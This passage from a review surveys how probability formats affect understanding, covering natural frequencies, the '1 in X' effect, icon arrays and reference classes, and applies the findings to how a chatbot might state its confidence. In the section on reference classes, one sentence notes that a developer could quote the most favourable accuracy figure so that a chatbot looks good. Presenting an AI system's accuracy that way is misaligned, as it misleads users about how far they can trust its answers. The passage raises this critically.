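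McDowell and colleagues are probably right about most screening tests, because the conditions are rare and low answers are close to the truth. But the errors on the placenta test are not just an artifact of scoring. An answer of "15 out of 10,000" is 60 percentage points too low, while 99.9% is 40 points too high. Tests that doctors use to confirm a suspicion are often like this, and a patient who takes the base rate as the answer will dismiss a positive result that is more likely right than wrong. If a leaflet writer or chatbot adds that "15 of the 25 women who test positive carry an affected child", the reader can skip the step that both groups got wrong.

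Pighin and colleagues also object that natural-frequency problems ask how many people in a new group will have the disease, while a patient wants to know her own chance of having it. Both questions have the same numerical answer, but these scores don't measure whether she would accept the group's figure as her own.

The scores also don't measure what people would do. But Hoffrage and Gigerenzer report one experiment that included a decision, in which law students and jurists assessed DNA evidence in criminal cases. When the evidence was given in natural frequencies instead of probabilities, correct inferences rose from 3% to 45% and participants convicted less often.

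### Several tests and other questions

All of these problems involve one test with two possible results and a disease that is either present or absent. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, gave medical students four harder kinds of problem: a test with three possible results, a test that could point to either of two diseases, two tests in a row, and three in a row. Natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers by 37 percentage points on average, about as much as in the simple problems.

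The students did not have to work out the effect of the later tests, because the text included the counts for each combination of results. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) had participants work out this effect themselves. In their preregistered crossover trial, each of the 329 students worked in both formats, in random order. The problem concerned a virus but used the counts from the mammography problem, so the chance of infection after one positive test was again 8 out of 103.

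The alternative format used odds and likelihood ratios. The odds of infection are the ratio of infected to uninfected people, here 10 to 990. The likelihood ratio of a positive test is the share of infected people who test positive divided by the share of uninfected people who do, here 80% ÷ 9.6%, or about 8. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 80 to 990 after one positive test. If a second test is also positive and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, multiplying by 8 again gives 640 to 990, a chance of about 39%.

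With natural frequencies, the second test takes more work. The reader has to turn "8 out of 10" back into 80% and apply it to the 8 infected people who have already tested positive, which leaves about 6. She then turns "95 out of 990" into 9.6% and applies it to the 95 false positives, which leaves about 9. The answer is 6 out of 15.

| | Correct with natural frequencies | Correct with odds and likelihood ratios |
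|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Only 12 of the 119 students who solved the one-test problem with natural frequencies also solved the two-test problem, compared with 29 of the 71 who used odds. Many students who failed with natural frequencies gave the same answer for two positive tests as for one. Neither format is good enough for readers who must combine two results without help, but Hoffrage and colleagues' findings suggest that many more would succeed if the text also said that 6 of the 8 and 9 of the 95 test positive again.

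The trial had no group that read percentages, so it does not show how much natural frequencies improve on the usual format. But it does show that format can affect people's opinion of a test. The students found likelihood ratios harder to understand, yet they rated the same test as more accurate when it was described that way.

The advantage of natural frequencies may also disappear when people are asked for a joint probability, such as the share of all women screened who have cancer and test positive. Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024), in *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, asked for joint probabilities with five kinds of text and diagram and found no general benefit of natural frequencies. The result depended on the diagram. In an earlier experiment that they cite, 48% of participants answered correctly from counts in a double tree, compared with 16% from probabilities. A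 double tree splits the cases by disease and then by test result, and also in the reverse order. With a two-by-two table, 52% answered correctly from counts and 78% from probabilities, probably because a table of probabilities shows the joint probability in one of its cells, whereas a reader of counts also has to find the total.

### What teaching adds

People can also learn to translate probabilities into natural frequencies themselves. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer describe a computer course by Sedlmeier that taught students to do this using tree diagrams and grids. A second group learned to insert probabilities into Bayes' rule. Right after the course, the first group had improved about twice as much as the second. Five weeks later, the typical student who had learned to use natural frequencies still solved 90% of the problems, while the typical student who had learned the formula solved 15%.

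Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage taught medical students in an ordinary classroom, using examples from human genetics. One group learned natural frequencies and the other learned Bayes' rule. Both groups improved, but when they solved a problem stated in probabilities two months later, almost three times as many students had benefited from learning natural frequencies as from learning the rule. The skill also transfers to harder problems. Hoffrage and colleagues taught students to use natural frequencies for simple problems only, and the students then solved 40% of problems with three possible test results and 81% of problems with two tests.

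Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, review training studies in which people learned to solve problems in either natural frequencies or probabilities and retained the skill. They argue that natural frequencies mainly help beginners, who have not yet learned any other method. Such training is realistic for overseers, who interpret alarms as part of their job, but few people will take a course before asking a chatbot about a test result.

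### Who benefits

Skill with numbers clearly helps in both formats. From the studies that measured it, McDowell and Jacobs estimate that natural frequencies raise success from 4% to 26% among less numerate people and from 15% to 51% among more numerate people. The more numerate gain more in percentage points (36 against 22), but the less numerate gain more in odds, which rise about ninefold for them and sixfold for the others. Percentage points are more useful to someone deciding how to write a leaflet, because they show how many extra readers will get the answer right. The estimates for less numerate people are very uncertain, and their true success rate with natural frequencies could be almost anywhere between 0% and 100%.

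Effort probably matters too. In studies that paid participants for correct answers, the success rate with natural frequencies was 23 percentage points higher than in studies that paid nothing. These were different studies with different participants, so payment may not explain the whole difference.

Professional experience does not guarantee a benefit. Sirota and colleagues cite a study of Down syndrome screening in which natural frequencies did not help pregnant women, their companions or midwives, and no midwife answered correctly. In the trial by Schulz and colleagues, fifth-year medical students did better with natural frequencies than with odds for one test, but among psychology students the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

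People such as the German physicians and medical students, who improved by 36 and 39 percentage points, have gained the most. They could add two counts and divide, but few could apply Bayes' rule to percentages. People with strong mathematical training can often solve the problems without counts, while many members of the public need clearer wording, a diagram or the finished answer in addition to the counts.

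## Percentages, "20 in 100" and "1 in 5" for a single probability

Someone reading a single statement of confidence only has to understand the number, judge how large it is and decide whether to check the answer. The Bayesian experiments required people to combine a base rate with error rates, so their success rates are a poor guide to whether a chatbot that is 80% sure of an answer should write "20%" or "20 in 100" for the chance that it is wrong.

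"20 in 100" is just "20%" with the percent sign written out. If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, a reader who wants to know how many of 40 answers to expect to be wrong must take a fifth of 40 in either format. As Gigerenzer points out, simple frequencies lack the computational advantage of natural frequencies. They could still be easier to picture or remember, but separate experiments would have to test that.

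### A label that spread

Many writers on health communication assumed that the Bayesian experiments had already shown which format is best for a single probability. *Communicating with Patients about Harms and Risks* (2005) credits Gigerenzer with showing that natural frequencies, such as "a one in five chance", are much easier to understand than "a 20% chance". That example involves only one event, so it is a simple frequency, not a natural one. *Communicating the Benefits and Harms of Colorectal Cancer Screening* (2014) made the same mistake when it rated the quality of 28 German leaflets and 13 booklets partly on whether they used "natural frequencies instead of percentages", with "80 out of 100" as an example. About half met the criterion. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* (2020) describes two Croatian trials that also used the term for statements such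 as "4 out of 10 people".

The *Annals* study that Gigerenzer criticised was a 2011 trial by Woloshin and Schwartz, and it is one of the largest direct comparisons of the two formats. As NEJM Clinician summarises it, nearly 3,000 American adults read tables of a drug's benefits and side effects in one of five formats, assigned at random:

- counts per 1,000;
- counts with a denominator that varied to keep the numerator above 1;
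- percentages;
- percentages with counts per 1,000;
- percentages with the varying counts.

Participants then answered 18 questions about the tables. Average scores were highest with percentages, but all the formats averaged between 13 and 14, a difference of less than one question.

Simple frequencies did slightly worse than percentages in a large randomised trial. Gigerenzer was right to object to the label "natural frequencies", but correcting it does not change the result. The number of figures in the tables may be one reason for it. In *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, 2021), nine specialists advise that percentages work better when people compare two chances, because each percentage is a single number and each frequency is two. A user who reads one statement of confidence has fewer numbers to keep track of.

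### What 316 papers found

The most thorough evidence comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, a systematic review of experiments on presenting health numbers to patients and the public. Its part on probabilities covers 316 papers and 1,119 findings (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025, *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*). A finding is the result of one comparison of formats for one task and one outcome, so a single experiment can supply several.

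Two articles from the project deal with single probabilities: *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* and *Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025). Part 1 covers what people can do with a number, such as find it, remember it or calculate with it. Part 2 covers how large the chance seems, how people feel about it and what they intend to do.

Two expert reviewers rated the credibility of each finding from 1 to 10, considering factors such as sample size and whether the formats were comparable. They excluded findings rated 4 or lower from their conclusions. They called the evidence for a conclusion strong if at least two credible findings supported it, including a highly credible one, and nearly all the others agreed. A single highly credible finding could count as weak evidence. They called the evidence insufficient if there was too little of it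 or the findings contradicted each other.

These grades reflect the quality and agreement of the findings, not the size of an effect. Two findings were enough for strong evidence that people remember a chart made of human figures better than one made of blocks. Eleven findings on calculating with different number formats were insufficient because they conflicted.

For the choice between a percentage and a simple frequency such as "20 in 100", the results are:

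| What the reader does | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judges how large the chance seems | No difference | Strong |
| Finds or remembers the number | Findings conflict | Insufficient |
| Calculates with it | Findings conflict | Insufficient |
| Decides what to do | Findings conflict | Insufficient |
| States which format she prefers | Findings conflict | Insufficient |

The second row combines identification, which means finding a number that is still in view, and recall, which means remembering it afterwards. Ancker and colleagues had to combine them because many papers did not report whether participants could still see the numbers. Woloshin and Schwartz found better identification with percentages, and a smaller study by Sinayev and colleagues also favoured percentages. Ruiz and colleagues found slightly better word-for-word recall with frequencies, while Henneman and colleagues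 found no difference. Identification probably matters more than recall for chatbots, because their answers usually stay on the screen, and the best evidence on identification slightly favours percentages.

The strong evidence in the first row is less conclusive than it sounds. Five credible findings showed no significant difference in how likely an event seemed. A sixth did show one, but it compared frequencies in running text with percentages in a table. But Bonner and colleagues cite experiments in which frequencies made risks seem larger than percentages did, especially to people who are poor with numbers. Both could be true, because Ancker and colleagues did not analyse groups of readers separately, and an effect limited to people who are poor with numbers could disappear in the average.

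Most of these outcomes are also only indirect evidence of the probability a reader infers. A reader may correctly report that the chatbot wrote "80%" and still believe the answer is almost certainly right.

Other choices, such as how many decimals to show, may matter more than the choice between "20%" and "20 in 100". A computer can easily print "19.73%", but in a large study by Witteman and colleagues, people remembered whole-number percentages best, and their recall worsened with each added decimal. They trusted percentages with no decimals or one decimal most. Extra digits also made the chance seem larger, though not steadily. Ancker and colleagues grade this evidence as weak because it comes from one study.

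An AI system can state either the chance that its answer is right or the chance that it is wrong. In all eleven findings on good outcomes, such as a vaccine working, people thought success more likely when they read the chance of success than when they read the matching chance of failure. Four of eight findings on bad outcomes showed the corresponding effect. A user may therefore think better of an answer described as "80% likely to be right" than of the same answer described as "20% likely to be wrong".

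### Why "1 in 20" seems larger than "5 in 100"

In *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) gave participants £1 in real money. Participants could give up 5 pence for certain or enter a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. Both options cost 5 pence on average. The researchers described the chance of losing as either "1 in 20" or "5 in 100".

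People who read "1 in 20" thought a loss was more likely than people who read "5 in 100" did. On an 11-point scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high", their average ratings were 4.07 and 3.06, a gap of 0.38 standard deviations. When the text described the lottery as a draw from a bowl of tickets, the averages were 4.27 and 2.93, a gap of 0.51 standard deviations. Across 11 earlier comparisons with 1,131 participants, the average gap was 0.42 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen reader of "1 in 20" gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of "5 in 100" about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

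The format also changed what people did. About 130 people took part in each of eight experiments:

| Description of the lottery | Certain loss | Rated the chance first | Chose lottery, "1 in 20" | Chose lottery, "5 in 100" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 5p | Yes | 52% | 68% |
| Chance only | 5p | No | 60% | 75% |
| Tickets in a bowl | 5p | Yes | 44% | 62% |
| Tickets in a bowl | 5p | No | 29% | 46% |
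| Tickets with a picture | 5p | Yes | 66% | 69% |
| Tickets with a picture | 5p | No | 47% | 68% |
| Tickets with a picture | 6p | No | 55% | 73% |
| Tickets with a picture | 7p | No | 74% | 70% |

Only four of the eight differences were statistically significant, three of them narrowly. But six of the eight were between 15 and 21 percentage points, all in the same direction. Across all eight experiments, 53% of people chose the lottery when they read "1 in 20" and 66% when they read "5 in 100".

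The 1-in-X effect is the tendency for a probability written as "1 in X" to seem higher or cause more concern. Ancker and colleagues reviewed 22 findings, of which 16 showed the effect and six did not, and they grade this as strong evidence. The evidence that the format changes what people intend to do is moderate and comes from three findings.

A rating scale cannot show which format people misread, because 5% has no correct place between "extremely low" and "extremely high". Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018), in *"1-in-X" bias*, also used objective measures and concluded that "1 in X" makes people overestimate health risks. Nobody has fully explained why, but one idea is that people can easily imagine a single case, perhaps themselves, which makes the event feel closer.

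The effect matters most to a chatbot's user when checking and not checking are about equally good. The traveller who wants to know when the last bus leaves should call the bus company if the chance of a wrong answer is above 1 in 12. If the chance is 1 in 14, skipping the call loses her 4.3 minutes on average, while calling takes 5. If "1 in 14" sounds alarming enough to make her call, she therefore loses less than a minute on average. When one option is clearly better, the wording may not change her decision. In the lottery experiments, the effect disappeared when the certain loss rose to 7 pence, although a single experiment of that size could have missed a modest effect.

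"1 in X" is also a clumsy way to express confidence. It can state a 50% or 33% chance of error but nothing in between, so a chatbot would have to round 40% or write "1 in 2.5". If an answer is 80% likely to be right, the chatbot can state only the chance of error, "1 in 5".

### Neglect of the denominator

Older research seems to predict the opposite of the 1-in-X effect. In experiments that Kirkpatrick and Epstein introduced in 1992, people could win by drawing a red jelly bean from one of two trays, one with 3 red beans out of 10 and the other with 30 out of 100. The chances were equal, but people tended to choose the tray of 100. A common explanation is denominator neglect, which means giving the top number of a ratio more weight than the bottom one. Someone who neglects the denominator should find "5 in 100" more worrying than "1 in 20".

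In the jelly bean task, people compared two ratios side by side, while in most experiments on the 1-in-X effect each person saw only one. This difference may explain the opposite results, but Pighin and colleagues note that researchers have not yet established when each effect prevails. Denominator neglect is well known, but the evidence for it is also mixed. Two findings by Yamagishi support it, but in most later attempts, changing the size of the denominator did not change how likely an event seemed. Ancker and colleagues grade the nine findings on this question as insufficient because they conflict. It is therefore unclear whether "200 in 1,000" would worry a chatbot's users more than "20 in 100".

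The case for keeping denominators the same is much better, because it makes arithmetic easier. Suppose a chatbot gives two answers with error rates of 25% and 20%. A reader can subtract "20 in 100" from "25 in 100" at once, but to subtract "1 in 5" from "1 in 4" she must first convert both to twentieths. She may also have to remember that the larger number, 5, belongs to the smaller risk. Four findings show that people calculate more accurately when denominators match. Ancker and colleagues grade this evidence as strong, although three of the four findings come from Garcia-Retamero and her colleagues.

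The evidence is weaker when people only have to pick the larger of two chances. Two highly credible findings favoured frequencies with the same denominator over "1 in X", but two others showed no difference. In one of the latter, by Cuite and colleagues, people did better with "1 in X" than with percentages.

Changing denominators can also mislead people about the size of a difference. Pighin and colleagues describe an experiment by Suk and colleagues in which people donated real money to one of two health campaigns. One campaign would reduce a death rate "from 1 in 181 to 1 in 667", and the other "from 55 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000". The reductions were the same, but more people chose the first campaign, and it received larger donations on average. A reader who looks only at the numbers that change sees a gap of 486 in the first description and 40 in the second.

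### Pictures of the whole group

An icon array is a grid of small symbols, each standing for one case, with some coloured to show how many cases have a certain outcome. For a 20% chance of error, a chatbot could display 100 squares and colour 20 of them. If it displayed only the 20 coloured squares, people would see only the numerator. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that a chance seems larger when the picture shows only the numerator than when it shows the whole group.

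There is strong evidence that a chance seems smaller when people see a full grid instead of a number, though several findings showed no difference. But adding a full grid to a frequency such as "20 in 100" does not change how large the chance seems. There is also moderate evidence that people calculate better with numbers and a picture than with either alone. A chatbot that shows a grid should therefore show the number too.

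People can more easily tell which of two grids shows the higher chance if the coloured symbols are grouped instead of scattered. Animation and interactive features have brought no clear benefit. In one study, people recalled a chance better from a still picture than from a spinner they could operate.

Pictures may not eliminate the 1-in-X effect. Pighin and colleagues showed some participants all the lottery tickets, with the losing ones in red. These participants' ratings of "1 in 20" and "5 in 100" no longer differed significantly. But when people chose without rating the chance first, the format still affected their choices in two of the three experiments with pictures. The researchers suggest that the picture encourages people to judge analytically when they rate the chance, but that a lone red ticket still affects them emotionally when they choose.

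### Recommendations and popular advice

The 2021 recommendations by Bonner and colleagues belong to a larger set for patient decision aids, the leaflets and websites that help patients choose between treatments. These were the work of invited experts who did not search the literature systematically. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues later compared all 35 recommendations in the set with the Making Numbers Meaningful findings. The main ones for a single probability fare as follows:

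| Recommendation | Support from the systematic review |
|---|---|
| Use either percentages or simple frequencies | Strong evidence that they seem equally likely; conflicting findings on recall and calculation |
| Avoid "1 in X" | Strong for perceived probability, moderate for intentions |
| Keep denominators the same | Strong for calculation, weaker for comparing sizes |
| Use pictures that show the whole group | Strong for avoiding exaggerated impressions |
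| Consider labels such as "high" or "normal" | Weak |

Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues found no evidence against any of the 35 recommendations, but the evidence for many of them was incomplete. The agreement is not fully independent, because Zikmund-Fisher helped write the recommendations and grade the evidence. Both groups conclude that no single format is best for every purpose. Bonner and colleagues also recommend naming the group that a percentage or frequency describes.

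Popular advice often recommends "1 in X", the one format that both groups warn against. Becker Medical Library's *Health numeracy*, a guide for people who communicate with patients and research participants, suggests writing "1 in 5 adults" instead of "20% of adults" so that readers don't have to calculate. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2018) found in *Health professionals prefer to communicate risk-related numerical information using "1-in-X" ratios* that health professionals also prefer to state risks this way.

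The advice makes some sense, because small whole numbers are familiar and some people have trouble with percentages below 1%, such as 0.1%. Bonner and colleagues suspect that these people struggle with moving decimal points rather than with understanding the risk. A frequency with a fixed denominator also avoids these small percentages, since a chatbot can write "2 in 1,000" for one answer and "5 in 1,000" for the next.

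For ordinary percentages, there is little reason to prefer "1 in 5". *Evidence based risk communication* (2014), a review of 84 articles, found the comparison between frequencies such as "1 in 5" and percentages such as "20%" inconclusive. A reader who sees "20%" doesn't need to calculate anything unless she wants to picture a group of people, and "20 in 100" also describes such a group.

A developer might still choose "1 in 5" to make users check more answers, because it can make an error seem more likely. But the same wording would exaggerate the risk for users who already check enough. Similarly, Bonner and colleagues reject the format in decision aids because these should inform patients without pushing them towards one option.

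## What a stated confidence counts over

Knowing which cases a chatbot's number describes matters more to the reader than whether it is written as "20%" or "20 in 100". *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) describes a psychiatrist who used to warn depressed patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem, such as impotence. Later he said instead that three to five of every ten people he prescribed it to had such problems, and his patients seemed less anxious. He then discovered that many had taken the percentage, which he meant as a share of patients, to mean that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

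The time period a probability covers can also be unclear. Trevena and colleagues give the example "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which a reader may take as her lifetime chance. If the figure is for people with pre-diabetes in a single year, and that rate stays the same, about 65 in 100 of them will have diabetes after ten years.

### A 30% chance of rain

In the autumn of 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what "There is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. The choices were rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last of these. When conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 out of 10 cases.

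Two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose "days" and about a quarter chose "time". In the four European cities, only a fifth to a third chose "days". People there most often chose "time", and they most often picked "days" as the least appropriate reading. "A percentage of days is most absurd," said one person in Milan. When asked to explain the forecast in their own words, several people in New York and Berlin said that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain, and one woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

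Experience with such forecasts explains little of this. Dutch media had published them since 1975 and Greek media never had, yet only New York stood out. Official explanations did not always help either. The Dutch weather service's website linked the percentages both to how certain the meteorologist was and to how many regions would get rain.

The "time" and "region" readings make rain certain and leave open only when or where it will fall. A farmer who reads a 20% chance of rain this way might needlessly put off a harvest. The misreading may do little harm in smaller decisions. The minimum chance of rain at which people said they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand averaged 56% for those who chose "days", 54% for "time" and 51% for "region".

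*Misinterpretations of precipitation probability forecasts* (1980), an older survey, found confusion about the event being forecast. Murphy and colleagues asked 79 people in Oregon what a rain forecast meant, to test whether people misunderstand the probability or the event it refers to. Only 3% chose the "time" reading and 3% the "area" reading. But 56% thought the forecast meant rain somewhere in the area, while 39% chose the definition Murphy considered correct, rain at any one point. So a forecast needs a clear event as well as a clear reference class.

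Gigerenzer and his co-authors thought that adding a sentence to name the reference class would be a simple remedy. But in *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, Juanchich and Sirota (2016) later reported two studies with 1,337 people in Britain and the United States in which naming the class helped only when the forecast also specified the area. Replacing the percentage with a verbal probability did not help, so the percent sign is probably not the cause of the misunderstanding.

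The surveys may also have made people look more confused than they were. In *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018), about a third of 92 Americans rated the "days like tomorrow" option as absolutely incomprehensible. A second sample could instead choose "30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", where the ensemble is the set of computer simulations behind a forecast. Of those who picked one of the listed readings, 67% chose this one, compared with 53% who had chosen "days" in earlier research. Some of the gain may be spurious, because 29% of people in a pilot study thought the new wording referred to forecasters' opinions. A second question avoided this problem by asking what was uncertain, and 73% correctly answered that it might not rain at all.

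### 85% of what?

"I am 85% confident" names no class either. Each misreading of the rain forecast has a plausible counterpart for a chatbot's answer:

| Reading of "30% chance of rain" | Counterpart for "85% confident" | What the reader then expects |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of days like tomorrow | 85% of answers like this one are right | The answer is probably right but may be wrong |
| 30% of the region or the time | 85% of the statements in this answer are right | Most of the answer is right and some of it is wrong |
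| 30% of meteorologists | 85% of sources, or of repeated attempts, agree | The answer is widely accepted |

Warren and colleagues report that people interpret an AI system's "confidence" in different ways. These interpretations can imply very different chances of error. If a stated confidence of 85% applied separately to each of ten unrelated statements, the chance that all ten were right would be about 20% (0.85¹⁰).

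Murphy's question about the event also applies here. Suppose the chatbot gives the traveller the time of the last bus, the stop it leaves from and the fare. If only the fare is wrong, she still gets home, but a strict grader would mark the answer wrong. The chatbot's 85% has no definite meaning until somebody decides which of these details must be correct for the answer to count as right.

### Turning a confidence into a frequency

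Restating any confidence as a frequency assumes that the model is calibrated, that one can name a class of similar cases, and that the case at hand is typical of that class. Under these assumptions, a chatbot could replace "I am 85% confident" with "about 85 in 100 answers like this one are right", by the definition of calibration. Cao and colleagues have tested a frequency sentence on readers.

All of this can hold for a well-studied type of question. Suppose a developer has graded 1,000 answers about bus timetables, all given at 85% confidence, and found 850 of them right. If the traveller's question is an ordinary one of this type, she learns something true and useful about it from the frequency.

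Now suppose somebody asks whether a treaty drafted last week will ever come into force. Nobody has graded answers about this treaty, and past treaties may differ from it in ways that matter. The chatbot can always fall back on a very wide class, everything it has ever said at 85% confidence. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues proposed wording for rain forecasts that uses a similar class, with rain following in 3 out of 10 "times when meteorologists make this prediction". That works well for meteorologists, who make the same kind of forecast every day and learn the next day whether it was right. But if most of a chatbot's graded answers were to exam questions, the class contains few cases like the treaty, and the chatbot's record is a poor guide to how often it is right about treaties.

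Calibration measured on one set of questions may also fail on another. Sánchez found that irrelevant documents in a folder lowered the accuracy of all six models tested. A developer who had tested only folders without such documents and then displayed "85 in 100 answers like this one are right" would have misinformed everyone whose folder contained them.

Restating a model's confidence as a frequency also makes a stronger claim. "I am 85% confident" expresses an estimate, which may be a poor one, while "85 in 100 answers like this one are right" describes a record and is false if the true count is 60. If nobody has graded such answers, writing "85 in 100" in place of "85%" makes an estimate look like a count.

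### One answer, several frequencies

Even with plenty of graded answers, the traveller's question belongs to many classes at once. Suppose that the developer's records contain 1,000 answers of all kinds given at 85% confidence, and that 850 of them were right. Within those records, narrower classes have different success rates:

| Class that includes the traveller's question | Graded answers | Right | Share right | Plausible range for the true share |
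|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers given at 85% | 1,000 | 850 | 85% | 83% to 87% |
| Those about bus timetables | 400 | 380 | 95% | 92% to 97% |
| Those about evening buses in small towns | 40 | 28 | 70% | 54% to 83% |
| Those about such buses on public holidays | 5 | 2 | 40% | 5% to 85% |

All four frequencies are true, and the model is perfectly calibrated at this level of confidence, but the traveller's decision depends on which frequency she uses. Her threshold is about 92%, so she should skip the call to the bus company if she uses the frequency for timetable questions in general, and make the call if she uses any of the others.

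This is the reference class problem. A narrower class resembles her case more closely but contains fewer answers, so its frequency is less certain. By the last row, the range is so wide that the count is almost useless. No formula picks the right row for every purpose, but the small-town figure is a strong warning here because even the top of its range is below 92%. A developer who wanted the chatbot to look good could report the timetable figure without lying.

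Sivaprasad and Reiter (2024), in *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models*, show the same difficulty with real data. They built a simple model that predicts whether a person will develop coronary heart disease within ten years, and it was right for 92% of the 456 people in the test data. For one large group of patients, a "low risk" result was based on 1,519 earlier cases. For a small group defined by age, cholesterol and alcohol consumption, it was based on 19. Patients in both groups could read that the model is 92% accurate, even though there is far more evidence behind the result for the larger group.

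Sivaprasad and Reiter also discuss an online tool that estimates the chance of having a baby through IVF. It might show a user a 35.04% chance after one complete cycle, along with a statement that approximately 35 of 100 couples would have a baby. Of the 37 patients whose feedback they examined, 24% said they did not understand what their results meant. The most common question was whether the prediction still applied to someone with characteristics the tool had not asked about.

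The tool uses British data from 1999 to 2008. Treatment has improved since then, and the model leaves out some known influences on fertility, such as weight and smoking. Other researchers have checked the model on more recent patients in another country, which gives some reassurance about its general accuracy. But that check doesn't show how far a particular smoker's chance differs from 35 in 100. To judge that, she needs to know who the 100 couples are and what the tool leaves out.

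### Whether one case can have a probability

The practical difficulty reflects an old disagreement about what probability is. For frequentists such as the mathematician Richard von Mises, probability theory concerns frequencies in a long series of events and does not apply to a single event. On this view, "an 85% chance that this answer is right" lacks a clear meaning until somebody names the series. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, used the distinction to defend ordinary people's reasoning. He argued that someone who is 85% confident in each of her answers and gets 70% of them right has not violated probability theory, because her confidence and her success rate are different kinds of quantity.

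The opposing view treats probability as a degree of belief, which needs no reference class. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues quote a 1971 definition by the meteorologists Murphy and Winkler, in which a forecaster's probability of rain is 3/10 if she is indifferent between receiving three dollars for certain and receiving ten dollars if it rains. The bet is only about tomorrow's weather, so she does not have to imagine a collection of similar days. A chatbot has no money to stake, but a user can read its 85% as advice that a ticket paying ten dollars if this answer is right is worth $8.50.

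The betting definition covers the new treaty, because a person can name a price for a ticket on an event that has no precedent. But it doesn't show whether that price is a good one. Checking that takes many forecasts, which is why even forecasters who define probability by bets are judged on a whole class of days. A frequentist has to judge which of the four sound frequencies in the bus table to use for tonight's journey, because the frequencies themselves don't determine the choice.

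Agreeing on a convention avoids much of the dispute. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, point out that experiments on confidence explicitly ask participants for calibrated figures. Someone who accepts that instruction and is right only half the time when she states 70% has failed at the task, whatever probability is. Their other example is a lawyer who tells her client that he is 99% certain to win. If she wins only 75% of the cases she describes this way, he has good reason to be upset. A chatbot's users are in the client's position, and most of them will care more about how often the chatbot is right at a given stated confidence than about what probability is.

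### Confidence in one answer and in fifty

People's confidence does not translate directly into a frequency either. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz 350 two-choice questions. Fifty were general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The other 300 asked which of two randomly drawn West German cities had more inhabitants. The students stated their confidence in each answer and, after every 50 questions, estimated how many of those 50 they had got right.

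| | General knowledge | Random pairs of cities |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in single answers | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Answers that were right | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Average error in the estimated number right, out of 50 | About 1 too low | About 9 too low |

On the general-knowledge questions, the students were overconfident by about 14 percentage points when they judged single answers, but their estimates of the total number correct were almost exactly right on average. This average makes them look somewhat more accurate than they were, because 44 students guessed too low and 35 too high, and these errors partly cancelled out. On the city questions, their confidence in single answers was accurate, but their estimates of the total were far too low.

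The researchers explained this by the reference class that each question brings to mind. Someone asked whether Heidelberg or Bonn is larger thinks of German cities and looks for clues, such as which one has a team in the top football league. When only one of two large West German cities had such a team, it was the larger city 91% of the time. But quiz writers like surprising questions, for which the usual clues fail, so people are too confident in their answers. Someone asked how many of 50 answers were right thinks instead of earlier quizzes and remembers how hard they were. When the cities are chosen at random, the clues work as well as usual, but remembering hard quizzes leads people to guess too low.

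The students also did not believe that 85% confidence meant being right 85 times in 100. At the end, they estimated what share of their answers at each level of confidence had been right. For answers given at 81–90% confidence, they estimated 73%, and the true figure was 75%. In a second experiment, the researchers told 97 new students that X% of the answers they gave with X% confidence should be right. These students were still overconfident by 14 to 16 percentage points on the general-knowledge questions. If people do not treat their own confidence as the share of answers that will be right, they may not treat a chatbot's stated confidence that way either.

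Brenner, Koehler and colleagues accept that the two kinds of judgement often differ, but dispute the explanation. Choosing questions at random does not always remove overconfidence. When Griffin and Tversky drew pairs of American states at random and asked which had more people, average confidence was 75% and accuracy 68%. Juslin and colleagues collected 25 sets of results from randomly chosen questions. All five sets in which people got 65% or less right showed overconfidence, and all four in which they got more than 78% right showed underconfidence. The difficulty of the questions therefore affects how well confidence matches accuracy, even when the questions are chosen at random.

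Brenner and colleagues also tested whether asking for a frequency eliminates overconfidence. They gave 39 Stanford students a short personality profile, such as "extrovert, intuitive, decisive", and a list of questions that other students with that profile had answered about themselves, such as whether they enjoyed gambling. Half predicted one person's answers and stated their confidence. The others estimated the percentage of people with that profile who had given each answer. The two groups gave nearly the same numbers, and both were much too high. The average judgement was 72.1%, while accuracy was 59.6%.

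Brenner and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from the evidence people consult, not the form of the question. A sports commentator judging one match compares the two teams, but when he estimates how many results he will predict correctly this season, he thinks of his past record. In the personality task, both groups had only the profile to go on. Their explanation fits the Konstanz results quite well, because there the two questions did lead students to different evidence. But it counts against the broader claim that overconfidence disappears once people think in frequencies.

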